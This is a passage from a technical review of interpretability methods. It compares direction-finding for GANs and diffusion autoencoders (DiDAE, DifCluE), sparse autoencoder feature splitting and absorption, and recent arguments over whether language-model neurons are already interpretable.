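Directions found with labels helped most with age, for which the earlier StyleSpace search had found no single channel. GANSpace did almost as badly on age as the single channel, so combining coordinates was not enough without a good criterion. The gender result is consistent with the attribute dependency comparison, in which a single channel made the cleanest edits. That comparison measured side effects for a given amount of change, while many of the single-channel edits here were too weak to change the gender label.

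The test favours the methods that use labels, because it judges them on the attributes for which they had labels. It would not detect a new hairstyle or a change of identity. For an analyst who does not know what to look for, the choice depends on what information is available:

| Method | What it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | a predictor for each attribute | attributes without a predictor |
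| GANSpace and weight factorisation | a person to name the directions | small changes, such as glasses |
| Li and Xu | the classifier, and labels for its target and known biases | biases close to the target |
| Doubinsky and colleagues | predictors, and examples of every combination | attributes outside the balanced set |
| Chen and colleagues | about 30 examples of each value | attributes without examples |
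| Luo and colleagues | a list of attributes in words, and trust in CLIP | anything not on the list |

Only the methods in the second and third rows can suggest an attribute that nobody has named, but they also protect least against mixing attributes. It is reasonable to use them to generate candidates, then collect labels for the attributes that people recognise and test each one with a conditioned or balanced direction.

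Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits were varied and high-quality but could be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents GANSpace as a way to control StyleGAN and BigGAN. The newest classifier explanations have mostly moved to learned features and to diffusion models, where researchers also search for directions.

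## Diffusion models, sparse feature dictionaries and language-model neurons

Recent tools for explaining image classifiers move a diffusion autoencoder's latent code along directions, as analysts do with a GAN's. Language-model researchers, by contrast, spent several years replacing neurons with learned features, and some now argue that single neurons were interpretable all along.

### Editing the code of a diffusion autoencoder

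To edit a photograph, an analyst needs both parts of its representation. The encoder computes the semantic code z, and running the denoising process backwards gives a noise map x_T from which the decoder can rebuild the photograph. The edited picture is

x̃ = Dec(x_T, z + αv),

where v is a direction and α is the size of the step. Reusing the noise map keeps the layout and texture close to the original.

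The weight vector of a linear classifier fitted to the codes, the obvious choice for v, combines everything the classifier responds to. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a classifier learned "blond" from faces in which hair colour nearly always agreed with gender. One step along its weight vector changed hair colour, make-up and gender together.

A class can also contain several looks. Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, created such a class by giving faces with bangs and faces with blond hair the same label. A single direction for this class would probably add a little of both features. They sorted the codes into two clusters, fitted a linear classifier to the clusters and used its weights as two directions. A separate network distinguished the two kinds of edited face 93 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for DISSECT,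 an older method that needs retraining whenever the analyst wants more explanations.

That test shows the two directions have different effects, but not that each changes only one attribute. Jain and colleagues also knew in advance there were two looks to find, whereas an analyst studying skin cancer, their motivating example, would not know the number.

### A dictionary of directions

Two papers from January and October 2026 replace the single direction with a dictionary, a list of directions v₁, v₂, … that together describe the code:

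z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …,

where z̄ is the average code and each c_k is a coefficient that the analyst can change separately. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, the January paper, introduced the system, called DiDAE, and the October paper extends it. DiDAE takes z from a foundation model such as CLIP, a large pretrained network that many classifiers can share, and trains only the decoder. The same dictionary can therefore help to explain many classifiers.

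The team tried three kinds of dictionary:

- With labels, it rotates the axes so that the first coefficients match the labelled attributes as closely as possible.
- Without labels, it can use principal component analysis.
- A sparse autoencoder learns a longer list of directions, of which only a few are active for any image.

The second kind reproduced the rotation problem. Each picture in the synthetic dataset Square shows a small square on a plain background, and the factors are the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The unlabelled dictionary recovered the brightnesses but mixed the two positions.

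#### How far to move

For each direction, the January version calculates the step that exactly reverses the score of a linear copy of the classifier. If the copy's weights are w and its score is w · z, the step is

δ = −2 (w · z) / (w · v_k) · v_k.

The dot product of this step with w is −2(w · z), so the score changes from w · z to −w · z. Algebraically, this works for any direction that is not perpendicular to w, even one that barely affects the score. Suppose w has length 1, the score is 1, and the classifier relies equally on m mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. Then w · v_k = 1/√m, and the step has length 2√m. The length is 2 with one direction and 8 with sixteen, and a step of 8 may take the code far from that of any real image.

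The October version moves a coefficient to the smallest or largest value it took on a validation set. This avoids extreme values of that coefficient, but an attribute spread over many directions may now fail to flip the decision at all. The paper acknowledges this problem for sparse dictionaries, where changing one coefficient within its range often cannot move an image across the decision boundary.

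Its remedy is a pair edit, which lowers one coefficient to its minimum and raises another to its maximum. This suits replacements, such as grass for rocks, but would not add an attribute that requires two coefficients to rise together.

#### How well the edits worked

The team tested the edits on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In the blond-hair task, gender predicted the label in 98 per cent of the training images. In the tumour task, the hospital that supplied the tissue predicted the label in every training image.

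The table compares DiDAE with the single direction of an ordinary diffusion autoencoder and with SCE, which uses gradients to optimise each image. A flip counts only if a second classifier also predicts the new class, which excludes many edits that exploit quirks of the first. Diversity measures how much the edits of one image differ. Gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy on balanced test images that closes when the classifier is retrained on edited images that changed its prediction but not the true class.

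| Task and method | Flips (%) | Diversity (%) | Gain (%) | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: single direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57 |
| Square: SCE | 92.1 | 73.3 | 90.6 | 0.02 |
| Square: DiDAE | 81.9 | 66.1 | 77.0 | 48 |
| Blond hair: single direction | 53.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Blond hair: SCE | 96.5 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| Blond hair: DiDAE | 58.9 | 71.8 | 35.5 | 14 |
| Tumours: single direction | 41.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
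| Tumours: SCE | 43.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| Tumours: DiDAE | 58.3 | 7.9 | 35.0 | 0.35 |

On faces, editing along the single direction flipped nearly as many decisions as DiDAE but hardly helped to repair the classifier. We would expect this if the single-direction edits changed hair and gender together, because they would then change the true class as well as the shortcut. But the single-direction model also used a different encoder and a fixed step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dictionary.

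SCE flipped far more decisions on faces, but its edits were less useful for repair. The team points to masks and textures in SCE's pictures that can fool several classifiers without showing a meaningful change. On tumours, DiDAE's gain had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, so its lead there is uncertain.

On Square, the labelled and unlabelled dictionaries produced almost the same gain, 79.2 and 78.2 per cent in a single run. Mixing matters only when it involves something the classifier uses, and neither the label nor the shortcut depended on position, so the mixed position axes did no harm.

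#### Removing one direction

If a foundation model stored gender along one direction, deleting that direction from the codes should prevent a new linear classifier from using gender. A further experiment relevant to completeness compared this deletion with retraining on edited images. On blond hair, deletion closed 22.6 per cent of the gap and retraining closed 70.6 per cent. On Square, deletion closed 53.4 per cent and retraining closed 84.7 per cent.

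The October paper concludes that foundation models spread a concept over redundant directions. This is plausible and matches the leftover copies that latent decimation found in the vowel model. The January paper notes another possibility, that deleting a direction also removes useful information if the direction mixes the shortcut with the true attribute. The experiment does not distinguish redundancy from mixing.

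### Which directions does a classifier use?

The October version can also rank a whole dictionary for a given classifier:

1. Fit a lasso that predicts the classifier's score from the coefficients, and keep the directions with nonzero weights.
2. For each image, move each remaining coefficient to the limit that pushes the score towards the other class. Skip the edit if the lasso predicts no flip.
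3. Decode the edited code and give the picture to the real classifier.
4. Encode the picture again and check that the coefficient moved the intended way.
5. Count the edits that pass both checks, and rank the directions by this number of verified flips.

AttFind also measured each edit's effect on the real classifier, but did not check whether the picture contained the intended change. Adding that check can change the ranking considerably. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the feature labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, the second-highest number, but only 4 passed. A feature for water jets had 444 predicted flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's answer and 92 passed both checks.

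*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports four tests. The accuracies in the table are averages over groups, so rare combinations of class and shortcut count as much as common ones.

| Classifier | What ranked highest | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in synthetic images | the true number and the planted one | 74% | 87% |
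| Crocodiles or lizards | two pairs for the animals, then three for the background | 57% | 64% |
| Freight or passenger cars | car body, then rail tracks and graffiti | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboats or lifeboats | the planted water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |

Two of the tests favoured a search over single features. In the first, the team trained the encoder on the true factors. In the fireboat test, the team planted the shortcut by selecting training images with the dictionary's own water-jet feature, so the shortcut could not spread over several features.

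The railway test is more interesting because nobody planted a shortcut. Earlier research had reported that graffiti misled classifiers of freight cars, but the effect of rail tracks was a new finding. The evidence that the repair helped is weak. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement.

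Both failures can still affect the ranking. Because a lasso discards duplicates, an attribute spread over several directions may lose most of them in step 1. If the attribute survives, each of its directions may be too weak to pass step 2. A direction that mixes attributes can pass step 4, which checks that the intended coefficient moved but not that the others stayed still. Many of the "tracks" edits rebuilt the whole scene, often leaving an empty view down the line with no car. These images flip the classifier, but they don't show that adding rails beside a car would do so.

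Feature names can also mislead. Two features automatically labelled "bin" and "travelling" turned out to change the body of the car. The pictures before and after an edit are better evidence of what a feature does than its name.

### How a sparse dictionary re-describes activity

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and in the terms used so far they are mixed coordinates.

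One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by placing them on nearly perpendicular directions. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic when the features are exactly perpendicular and do not line up with the neurons, as in the rotated code.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find better axes. It turns the activity z into a long list of coefficients c, most of them zero, and rebuilds z as a weighted sum of learned directions. A common training objective is

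‖z − (c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …)‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients. Some versions instead allow at most K nonzero coefficients. Each feature should then be active on few inputs and be interpretable on its own.

The penalty matters because it differs between a clean code and a rotated one. Suppose two attributes each add a vector of length 1 to the activity, and the vectors are perpendicular. The table gives the total size of the coefficients.

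| What is present | One feature per attribute | The same features turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| one attribute | 1 | 1.41 |
| both attributes | 2 | 1.41 |

If a share p of the cases with at least one attribute have both, the average penalty is 1 + p for the clean code and 1.41 for the rotated code. The penalty therefore favours disentanglement when p is below 0.41 and mixing when the attributes occur together more often than that.

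The method can work very well when sparsity suits the data. Each synthetic image of numbers contains about four of a thousand possible three-digit numbers. Setting one coefficient to zero removed the corresponding number and left its neighbours intact. But each number is rare and shares no meaning with the others, unlike most attributes of faces or words.

### Feature splitting

Researchers see feature splitting when they train dictionaries of different sizes on the same activity. One feature in the small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in the large dictionary. For example, a dictionary of 512 features for a small language model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three for base64, including one for digits and one for letters in base64 text.

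Splitting base64 across three features means low completeness for someone looking for base64 as a whole. If the three features are equally important, the completeness score is 1 − log₄₀₉₆ 3 = 0.87, which looks high only because the dictionary has 4,096 features. The split isn't a problem for someone looking for digits in base64, as with the separate properties of voice and lighting.

Splitting also differs from the earlier example of an attribute spread over sixteen coordinates, where every coordinate contributed a small part of the change on every image. After splitting, one feature can contribute the whole effect, but only in some cases. This is similar to how the VAE used two coordinates for different ranges of hue. A search of single features would find a strong effect but could underestimate how often the model relies on the general concept.

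### Feature absorption

In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. In the usual example, researchers trained linear probes to recognise the first letter of a word and compared them with dictionary features for the same letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not fire on some words that do, such as "short", although the probe detected the letter in the model's activations.

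The penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" adds the vector s to the activity, and the word "short" adds a perpendicular vector t as well, both of length 1. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the activity perfectly:

| Dictionary | Coefficients for other S words | Coefficients for "short" | Total for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

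The second dictionary has a lower loss, so training tends to produce it. The feature for "short" now also encodes the word's first letter, and the feature for S no longer fires on "short".

Absorption lowers completeness, because the letter S now depends on two features, and disentanglement, because the feature for "short" now represents both the word and its first letter. But the scores may barely change. If "short" makes up 1 per cent of the S words and importance follows that share, the effective number of features for S is only 1.06. Testing the S feature on its strongest examples will also miss the problem, because the feature does not fire on the exceptions. Yet switching off the S feature would have no effect on the model's spelling of "short".

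### Scoring a dictionary

Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders scored low only on completeness, as we would expect if splitting is common and absorption is relatively rare.

However, a dictionary can score high even when it leaves concepts out. Joshi and colleagues prove that factors missing from a code lower neither disentanglement nor the version of completeness that weights factors by importance. If a dictionary captures one of ten concepts perfectly and drops the other nine, both scores approach 1 with enough data, and only informativeness, at about 0.1, reflects the loss. A dictionary of readable features may therefore omit the attribute an analyst needs.

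It is also easier to read a single feature than to change only that feature. The directions in a sparse dictionary are not perpendicular, so moving the activity along one also moves it partly along others. DiDAE's edit leaves the other coefficients unchanged by definition, but they may differ when the edited picture is encoded again.

### Returning to neurons

A language model's MLP layers process each token (a word or part of one) separately, and each neuron in these layers computes one number per token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the model then multiplies this number by a vector fixed for that neuron and adds the result to its running state. Neurons are therefore coordinates that the model itself uses, and analysts can study them without training a dictionary.

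In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the case against neurons rested on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. One of the original examples seemed to show a vision model storing a car feature among dog neurons and recovering it later, but Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it.

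The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

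How many functions a neuron has depends partly on how we count. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one function with offshoots, but someone who compared only the texts might count two. Including weaker activations also adds related meanings, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90 per cent as a precise score.

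Counting poles separately also matters for traversals. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main concept at each pole, since 0.9² = 0.81. If those two concepts differed, moving the neuron from −3 to 3 would change one and then the other, so the neuron would still count as a mixed coordinate.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older vision model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This looks like feature splitting without a dictionary, because "car" can spread over more neurons as the network grows even when each neuron is easy to interpret.

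### Testing what neurons do

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero in the parts of the model they studied, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped these roles into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

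Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which another model used to predict the neuron's behaviour. It predicted whether a neuron would fire with 95 per cent accuracy when the comparison was random text, a fairly easy test because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the team replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be restored. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

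Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only what makes it fire. In work for Anthropic, they read these contributions with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

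It matters whether a neuron is judged by the texts that activate it or by its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is mixed if judged by the texts that activate it, but its output has one clear function. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

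This is good evidence that moving one neuron often has a simple effect. But with the qualification "at once", a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another without counting as a failure. Disentanglement as Eastwood and Williams defined it would count both concepts, because it covers everything a coordinate encodes across the data.

The difference may partly reconcile these results with *NeuronScope* (2026), which starts from the observation that many neurons fire on several distinct patterns. Its system describes each pattern separately, and these descriptions predicted activations better than single descriptions did across three open language models. An analyst needs to know all of a neuron's patterns to use it as a detector, but may care more about its output when switching it on.

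### Clean neurons can still share a fact

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. The neuron basis can therefore have high disentanglement but low completeness.

A search that tests neurons one at a time could miss a fact that is spread across several of them. Suppose twelve neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 8. Switching off one neuron reduces the lead from 4 to 3, so the answer stays the same. It changes only when five are off. Measuring scores instead of answers would reveal twelve small effects, and the analyst could more easily recognise that they belong together if the neurons were easy to interpret.

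The number of neurons to consider is large and seems to grow. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

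| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These numbers show that even when only a small percentage of neurons are active, there can be far too many to inspect one by one. The numbers do not measure completeness, because predicting one token may require thousands of attributes, each with its own neuron.

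The same study questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group untouched. With that group included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 per cent if all neurons are ranked together. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The study has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, or tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

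Another objection is that a neuron description that fits the ordinary text researchers judge it on may not fit unexpected situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was meant to help anticipate problems in such situations. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to closed models with unpublished architectures, although testingthewaters expects at least some of them to transfer.

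Practical tests have given mixed results so far. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training on labels. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine many weak signals, so some of the gap may come from information in neurons that the selection left out. The chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.
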